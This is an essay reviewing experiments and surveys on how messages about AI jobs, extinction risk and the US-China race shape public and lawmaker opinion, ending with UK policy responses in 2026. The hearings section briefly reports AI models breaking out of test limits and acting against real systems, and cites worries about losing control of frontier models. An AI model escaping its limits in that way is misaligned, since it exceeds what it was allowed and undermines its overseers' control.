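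The same article reports that the short forecasts did not meaningfully change people's expectations of when job losses would occur. If Dana, the Ohio bookkeeper, reads that AI will replace workers in 2026 and doesn't believe it, she has no new reason to support retraining. Menon and Zhang therefore could not find out what people would want from the government if they did come to expect rapid change. People who doubted the earliest date were right, since 2026 is nearly over and AI has not replaced workers on a large scale.

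Zhang and Allan Dafoe had already looked for an effect of timing in a survey of 2,000 Americans, published in January 2019. They asked whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they destroyed, and randomly varied whether the question mentioned 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. The differences between the groups' answers were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.22), according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. In each group, about a quarter said they didn't know. Perhaps people have a general feeling about AI and jobs and give much the same answer whatever the period, though neither experiment tested that directly.

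### Extinction and present harms

Critics of AI companies, including Emily Bender, argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

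Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a few opening lines, about AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in June, it rose by 0.31, or about 3% of the range, and that rise could be due to chance.

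Deciding what could be due to chance takes some care here, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of one in 20, three or four of them would look like real effects through luck alone. They therefore adjusted the *p*-values upward to allow for the number of tests. These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines on how people rated AI's present harms:

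| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
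| Impact if they occur (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

These numbers should be negative if catastrophe headlines distracted people, but only one is, and that result did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in every group in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about present harms. But participants didn't have to give up one story to read another, whereas a newspaper that prints an article on extinction has less room for one on biased hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, citing the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less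 visible. It also notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main text of their article doesn't report the results, so it shows that the headlines changed beliefs but not whether they increased support for regulation.

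### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk of extinction. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to make AI a more prominent public issue.

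In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most likely more often than as least likely. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message persuasive.

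Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero.

Extinction ranked fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

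The ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. There was no control group, and someone who would never sign a petition still had to name the message most likely to make her sign one. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. News of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot had spread widely two months earlier, which probably helped the messages about children.

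Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

Their ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results. A headline about extinction can make someone think a catastrophe is more plausible but give her less desire to act than a message about her daughter's school would.

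### A politician's statement and a petition

The largest of these experiments measured policy views and willingness to take collective action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. About 3,300 were in a control group, and the others each read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician.

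The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points:

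| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention by politicians, but did not noticeably increase willingness to sign a petition. Support for intervention rose by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. The 2.7-point rise in Germany could be due to chance. Among Americans, the optimistic statement lowered support by 5.7 points, almost as much as the pessimistic one raised it, so the two might largely cancel out in a real campaign.

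It was also unclear what people wanted politicians to do. When respondents picked policies from a list of nine, all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, education and limits on large technology companies. One of the three was optimistic, so greater fear of AI can't be the main cause. People could pick as many policies as they liked, and reading anything about AI may have led them to pick more. A tax on robots was an exception, as it had clearly more support among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

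Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilize. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one. The decline is clear only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign a petition by 5.1 points. The declines in Germany and Italy were between 1.4 and 3 points, and any of them could be due to chance.

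Far fewer people signed a petition than said they would. At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to their chosen petition on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the messages people had read, so they could measure only how the messages affected what people said they would do.

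The effects did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again in December and January, the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene (*p* = 0.80) or on any particular policy. If people from all four groups returned at similar rates, the follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

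The survey also tested knowledge, with a small payment for correct answers. Only about 12% of the control group came within five of the true number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Most people guessed too high, so poor knowledge of automation does not always mean underestimating it. The survey also found that 24% knew that language models work by prediction.

### The arms race

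Zhang and Dafoe's survey, published in 2019, also included the best-known experiment on the contest with China, reported in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 respondents first read that leading analysts said an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Three of the four groups then read a short news article. In one, a senior American security official said that the country should invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

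Everyone then said how far they agreed with two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the report. This may mean 0.27 of a point on an agreement scale, a smaller change, because Zhang and Dafoe give the results of other experiments in the survey that way. None of the articles changed support for cooperation.

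Musk's article worked and Hawking's did not, but the articles differed in both the messenger and the appeal to humanity, and with about 500 people in each group, the gap could be partly due to chance. The result is therefore not strong evidence that Musk was the better messenger or that the appeal to humanity weakened the warning.

Most respondents did not see military AI investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. Among people who read Musk's warning, the correlation was −0.12, still weak but the strongest of any group. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that messages about the dangers of an arms race need to explain that military investment may make cooperation less likely.

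The experiment can't show the effect of race framing, because the control group also read that an arms race was beginning. If that statement made people more eager to compete, it did so in all four groups. The shared text may also explain why the official's call to stay ahead of China had no effect, since every participant had just read that both countries were investing billions.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked a random half of respondents to rate American AI research against that of other industrialized countries, and the other half to rate China's. 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of Chinese research. The difference is small, but Americans were already inclined to rate Chinese research at least as highly as American research six years before DeepSeek released R1.

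No large experiment since then appears to have compared race framing with another way of presenting AI policy. The only newer study that comes close, a post titled *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a website popular with AI safety researchers. Participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. The result is very limited evidence about the public because each group had only about 20 people, all from one online community.

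The recent polls from RAND and Change Research can't show whether mentioning China changes people's answers, because neither had a comparison group that saw the same questions with China left out. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking 1,000 people whether companies should have to pass safety tests before releasing a new model, and asking another 1,000 the same question after a sentence saying that China is close behind. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, so a larger one would show that mentioning China affects the answers.

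### Why concern may not change policy views

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support for regulating AI among people who knew more about it and among those who saw it as a high risk. It is therefore surprising that Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern but did not change policy views.

This may be partly because messages that raise concern change policy views too little for experiments to detect. Suppose a forecast makes an extra 10 people in every 100 worry about losing work to AI, and worried people are 20 percentage points more likely than others to support retraining. Even if worry accounts for that whole difference, the forecast would raise support for retraining by only 2 points (10% of 20). An experiment with 610 people in each group would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Larger samples would show whether messages are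 changing policy views in this way.

Disbelief also explains much of Menon and Zhang's result, at least for the differences between the three dates, because people who don't believe a date won't respond to it. Lammers and colleagues' coronavirus exercise may have worked better partly because participants calculated the new numbers themselves.

A single short text may be too little to change anyone's politics. The best evidence for this is that Battiston and colleagues found effects about twice as large as in the full sample among their 8,846 most careful respondents, who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the statements. This is suggestive at most because, as the researchers point out, careful readers may differ from others in more than their attention. A proper test would give some people one article and others a series over several weeks.

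Another possibility is that nearly everyone who could support a policy already does. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, which leaves little room for a message to raise the figure. But this can't explain all the results. Universal basic income divides Americans, so Menon and Zhang's forecasts had room to increase support for it. And in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, support for intervention started at 64% and still rose.

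The ceiling effect seems to matter more for beliefs than for views on policy. Before reading anything, respondents in Battiston and colleagues' experiment described in their own words how AI was changing work. The pessimistic statement led people to mention job losses more often, but mainly those who had started out optimistic, since people who were already pessimistic had less to learn from it.

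People may also wait for a party or leader they trust to tell them which policy fits their concern. These experiments can't test this, because none randomly varied whether a real party supported a proposal. Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician. Musk and Hawking were real, but each was paired with a different message, so the effect of the speaker can't be separated from the effect of the message.

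Some people may not believe that political action would help. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as political, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone who thinks this way might respond to a frightening forecast by signing up for an evening course without changing their vote. Focus groups can't show how common this view is. To test this explanation, researchers could give everyone the same warning and tell a random half about a law that a public campaign had brought about.

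A more personal message might have more effect on policy views. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and other researchers showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers who watch AI do their job may think first of restricting it, so a study that asks only about benefits or retraining could miss the effect.

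The existing data most strongly support disbelief as an explanation for the three dates, and they rule out a ceiling effect as a complete explanation. They can't separate the influence of brief exposure, missing political cues and doubts about whether action helps, since any of these could leave a respondent unmoved by a warning.

### Results from 2024 in late 2026

Most of these experiments took place in 2024, when parties had said little about AI. Battiston and colleagues counted the topics in party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 onward and in the main parties' most recent election programs in the three countries they studied. AI and automation did not feature prominently in either. The effects of the statements they tested also did not differ significantly between the left and the right.

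American voters now have clearer signals to follow. President Trump has said that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and Republicans in the Pew Research Center poll were much keener than Democrats on leading in AI. A message about the race might therefore divide voters by party today in a way it would not have in 2024. But Joe Biden also stressed keeping AI from America's adversaries, so Democrats have heard a version of the argument from their own side.

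Support for AI regulation is less clearly partisan. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that political ideology did not predict support across the seven countries it studied. But Swartz reports that Republican voters are more opposed to AI rules than Democrats or independents, and an average over seven countries could hide a division that exists mainly in one of them.

More people have also made up their minds about AI. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the fall in willingness to sign a petition came from people who began without a definite view of AI's effect on work, so the effect should be smaller now if there are fewer such people. Forecasts may also have become more believable, because people who have watched an AI agent do a morning's work have less reason to dismiss a date in the near future, or less believable, because people who read in 2024 that job losses would come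 in 2026 have now lived through that year.

The low priority Americans give AI has changed less. In May 2026, the commentary *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI was still not among their 20 most important issues, although a January survey by the pollster David Shor had found it rising faster than any other issue. Warnings about AI still have to compete for attention with concerns such as grocery prices, as they did in 2024.

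A single message probably still has a small effect that soon fades, because nothing in the past two years has made people more attentive to survey texts. The exact effect sizes are less reliable. Menon and Zhang's experiment would be the easiest to repeat, with a larger sample and with 2028, 2032 and 2062 in place of the old dates. Researchers could first check whether the forecasts had changed anyone's expectations, then compare policy views between people who read different dates.

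## What moves legislators and officials

A legislator who believes a warning about AI can propose a bill the same week, while a voter usually has to wait for an election to act on it. But pollsters know far less about legislators' beliefs than about voters'. No published survey appears to have asked members of Congress or British MPs when they expect advanced AI. Nor does any appear to have asked officials and voters the same questions about its pace, so nobody can say with confidence which group understands it better. The evidence on what gets officials' attention is stronger because researchers have run experiments on them.

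### Surveys of officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who thought it would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a larger increase among Republicans than among Democrats.

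Just over half the officials (52%) said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict and the chance of war between great powers, the questions closest to the contest with China. Most American adults in Gallup's 2026 poll considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Feeling informed enough to make a decision requires more than feeling somewhat knowledgeable, and the officials answered at least three years earlier.

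British MPs were no more confident. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov survey from June of that year, 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. In another YouGov survey, of just over 100 MPs on which uses of AI they trusted, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content (Carter, *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do*).

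Surveys in Washington have mostly covered AI regulation and use. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state regulation. Hawkins's *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of the 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Neither result shows how capable respondents expect AI to become.

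*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest survey on timelines, conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026, among 111 national security specialists. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Sixty-three percent of the specialists expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

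LEAP's experts, who answered at about the same time, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, so by that standard the specialists don't seem to underestimate AI's pace. But "AGI-like" may be a lower bar than LEAP's definition, and more than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An official who deals with farm subsidies might answer quite differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* quotes a member of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, as saying the surveyed group had been "very difficult to reach in the past".

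Public statements are the best substitute for a survey of members of Congress. *What Washington says about AGI* (2026), a post on LessWrong, used one AI model to collect every member's remarks and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Few took it seriously, and there was no obvious difference between the parties. For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, the search found no substantial quotes on AI. According to the post, the scores are noisy. Silence is also weak evidence of ignorance, since a member who expects AGI by 2030 may think that mentioning it would win no votes.

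NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a second database of statements and bills, which showed that views on AI now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails. This is compatible with the first finding, which concerns how powerful AI might become rather than what the government should do. Similarly, Hatz and colleagues found that local officials differed by party more over policy than over AI's likely effects.

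Legislators who want to learn more have little help. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. Outsiders who offer a clear explanation can therefore have some influence, and several researchers have tried to measure how much.

### An email about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random, so each email went to about 1,200 offices.

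Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics and society. One story was about the growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

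The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story than with the control emails, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. In 2021, legislators engaged equally with the message about ethics and the one about competing with other countries, which was the closest thing to race framing in the experiment. Schiff and Schiff report that this was true regardless of party.

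These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control emails, a 34% increase would mean 13 or 14 in every 100. The control emails also gave busy aides little reason to click, because they described a think tank. The experiment may therefore show only that legislative offices would rather read about AI than about the organization writing to them.

A click also doesn't show that a legislator will vote differently. Suppose an aide to Dana's state representative opens the story about Robert Williams. The aide may be drafting a bill to limit facial recognition, looking for arguments against one, or just curious, and the researchers would record the same click. The representative may never hear about the story. Even a representative who attended the webinar and was convinced probably had no AI bill to vote on, because legislators in all 50 states together introduced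 only about 35 in 2022, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Email is therefore a cheap way to reach legislators who are new to the subject, but it works worst in part-time legislatures, which have the fewest staff.

### From a briefing to a signature on a bill

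The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured legislators' support for real bills, which is closer to a vote. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), he described working as an unpaid intern for a veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature in 2015. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. For each legislator, he picked four of the bills at random, handed over about a page of research and talked for about 15 minutes. He could then compare support for those four bills with support for the other 12.

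He estimated that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one of them to cosponsor a bill, or publicly sign on as a supporter. He returned in 2016 to test whether the information spread. Legislators there shared offices, and the office mates of those he briefed also became more likely to cosponsor. This indirect effect was about 60% as large as the direct one, or one extra cosponsor for every 33 legislators briefed (20 divided by 0.6).

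One in 20 is a good result for 15 minutes, but these bills were easy to support. Few politicians oppose helping veterans, and Zelizer had the Speaker's permission and a place in the caucus. Some of the bills still failed, including one to extend scholarships for students in military training, which died because it cost money. Zelizer expects information from briefings to spread less on contested issues, where legislators are already better informed. AI drew little attention in most statehouses in 2021, but the fight over AI rules is now much more like those contested issues.

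Christian Fong, another guest in the same interview, studied how expertise spreads in Congress. When a member joins a committee mid-session, colleagues who usually cosponsor her bills vote with her about four more times that session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so this removes a noticeable share of the remaining disagreement. Briefing a few trusted members of the right committees may therefore do more to help Congress understand AI than writing to every member.

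In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts*, Nathan Lee (2021) showed state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, some awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. The officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences toward the evidence in both cases. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, forecasts of job losses made ordinary Americans more concerned but didn't change their policy views.

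The comparison probably makes officials look better than it should, because Lee gave them settled findings, while Menon and Zhang gave the public disputed predictions. Experts' predictions about AI's pace differ by decades, so a legislator can find an expert to support almost any view.

### Whether politicians follow the public

Voters might also educate politicians by talking about AI themselves. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets about AI with tweets about AI by members of the 115th and 116th Congresses, which sat from 2017 to the start of 2021. He used time-series models to find out whether the public's messages came first. In its simplest form, such a model is

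*C*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *C*(*t* − 1) + *c* · *P*(*t* − 1) + error

where *C* is the amount Congress tweets about AI in a given period and *P* is the amount the public does. The term with *b* allows for the fact that a busy period in Congress tends to follow another busy one. If *c* is clearly above zero, public discussion helps predict what Congress will talk about next.

Public attention to AI led congressional attention overall, but when Schiff separated the messages by subject, the public led only on AI's economic side. A surge of public tweets about ethics did not make members of Congress more likely to take up ethics.

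This doesn't prove that the public influenced anyone. Both groups could have been reacting to the same big news story, with ordinary users responding faster than congressional offices. People who tweeted about AI in 2018 were also far from typical voters, and a tweet commits a politician to very little. Still, the result suggests that campaigners can't assume politicians will pick up whatever aspect of AI the public is discussing.

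### Briefing the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assured her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it.

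These are the impressions of a campaigner who had a reason to find that lawmakers needed briefing. But they are among the few first-hand reports of what legislators know, and the lawmakers she describes resemble ordinary users who judge AI by a weak chatbot.

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs regard extinction from AI as a serious risk, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. According to a later post by García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, MPs and staffers who saw a draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". About one in three of the first 70 lawmakers briefed signed the statement.

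The statement had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The post calls this one of the fastest campaigns in recent British politics and recommends giving ControlAI more money. It also declares a conflict of interest, because the writers belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff.

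The signatures are impressive for a team of about three people who started without contacts in Parliament. But without a comparison group, we can't tell from the 48.5% how much the briefings changed anyone's mind, because a politician who agrees to discuss the dangers of superintelligence for 45 minutes is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the email. ControlAI could measure its effect by inviting a randomly chosen half of the remaining parliamentarians this year and comparing what the two halves sign and say.

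Signing is also weak evidence that someone understands how fast AI is moving. The statement gives no dates, so a lawmaker who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away could sign it in good conscience.

The campaign's signatures have not come in faster over time, although García Martínez writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster". The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about 15 months after the first briefings, and reached 125 five months later, so the average fell from nearly seven a month to five. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125. García Martínez may have been thinking of speeches and questions, which did become more common in the winter of 2025–26.

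Parliament's records confirm several of those. MPs debated AI safety on December 10, 2025, in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where they can't vote on the subject they debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The House of Lords debated superintelligence on January 29, 2026, and Lord Tarassenko said it would take "superhuman effort to give an intelligent speech on this topic in four minutes" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

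Five days later, Baroness Berger, who by July was leading the campaign for ControlAI, asked the government when it expected superintelligence. The government replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It was therefore aware of the short timelines but attributed them to others.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the organization "sparked" two Lords debates. The official record can confirm that a debate took place but not why. García Martínez herself names other causes, including sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

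Changes in law are harder to find. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. Sobel also introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

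An older campaign shows that signatures can lead to legislation. In 2005, Friends of the Earth began asking MPs to support a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. By then 412 MPs, or 64%, had signed, and around 200,000 people had written to their representatives. ControlAI has signatures from roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%. Its opponents also have better access to ministers. By lgonza's count, ministers met with the industry and its allies about AI at least 530 times between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and with ControlAI about once.

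### Hearings and hacking incidents

Members of Congress have expressed alarm about AI in hearings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, who called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". At the same House hearing, the Republican Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

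A hearing is poor evidence of what Congress as a whole understands. Committee leaders choose the witnesses, the members who attend are often those already interested, and members have a reason to ask frightening questions because they make good video clips. Johnson's remark suggests that some members learned something new, but we can't tell from it whether they felt the same urgency a month later. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects of frightening messages on ordinary people had disappeared when they questioned the same people again.

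Security incidents involving AI seem to have moved Congress faster than testimony has. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other cases followed in which AI models broke out of test limits and acted against real systems. By August 3, the leading Republican and Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI, and state attorneys general had told the company to keep its records, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties were proposing policies amid growing concern that developers could lose control of frontier models.

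Asking for a briefing is easy, and none of these responses is a law. Still, the timing makes it much easier to link Congress's response to the incidents than to link a speech to a briefing held months earlier. Years of warnings may also have helped members recognize what the incidents meant.

### What the British prime minister said

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". He was answering the Labour MP Liam Byrne at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

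This was a clear change from what British leaders had said earlier in the year. In January, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. In another answer in March, he attributed concern about losing control of AI to "many experts". In July, shortly before Burnham took office, Naughton (2026) wondered in *The six principles of AI* whether Burnham had thought much about the subject. "If he has, he’s been keeping it to himself," Naughton wrote.

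The change may partly reflect who was speaking. Narayan was a junior minister giving cautious written answers under the previous prime minister, while Burnham was speaking in person. But other leaders had moved in the same direction. Heads of state issued a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, responded to it in September.

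Burnham named a text that influenced him, which politicians rarely do. The day before the hearing, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and he read parts of it aloud. In it, the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

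The letter can't have been the only cause. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter arrived, and he also credited conversations with other leaders. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had just made the danger concrete, and he told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham took office.

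Burnham dropped some of the institute's caution. Its letter described the authors as "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outrun human control, and he read those words to the committee. But in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he states without qualification that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The same announcement describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which is wrong, since the AI 2027 scenario had predicted even faster progress. Burnham is overstating AI's pace here rather than underestimating it.

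Burnham backed his words with some action. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and Britain will seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control. The recent budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defenses. But he asked AI companies to be open about risks and did not announce a law requiring it. He also promised to pass the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend. The only change he announced was a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services, and he did not mention a power to shut down dangerous AI.

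## Appeals to the public: win the race, slow it or stop it

Andy Burnham treated the pace of AI as a reason to insist on human control. Others who think AI is moving just as fast want their country to speed up, or want everyone to give up the most powerful systems. People who learn how quickly AI is improving still have to choose among these aims, and they usually learn it from someone who is promoting one of them.

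### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known call to win the race, *Situational Awareness* (2024), two months after OpenAI fired him from his job as a researcher. He wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the survival of the free world would depend on who reached it first.

Aschenbrenner conveys speed by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power used for training grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and that better algorithms add as much again. Together they multiply "effective" computing power by ten each year, and by 10,000 in four years. To put this in terms of school ages, he says that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and that another jump of the same size should follow by 2027.

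Comparing models to children of different school ages makes the growth easy to picture, but it is also the weakest step in the argument. The arithmetic gives an amount of computing, and how much ability that amount produces is a matter of judgment. A preschooler can also do things GPT-4 couldn't, such as find her shoes.

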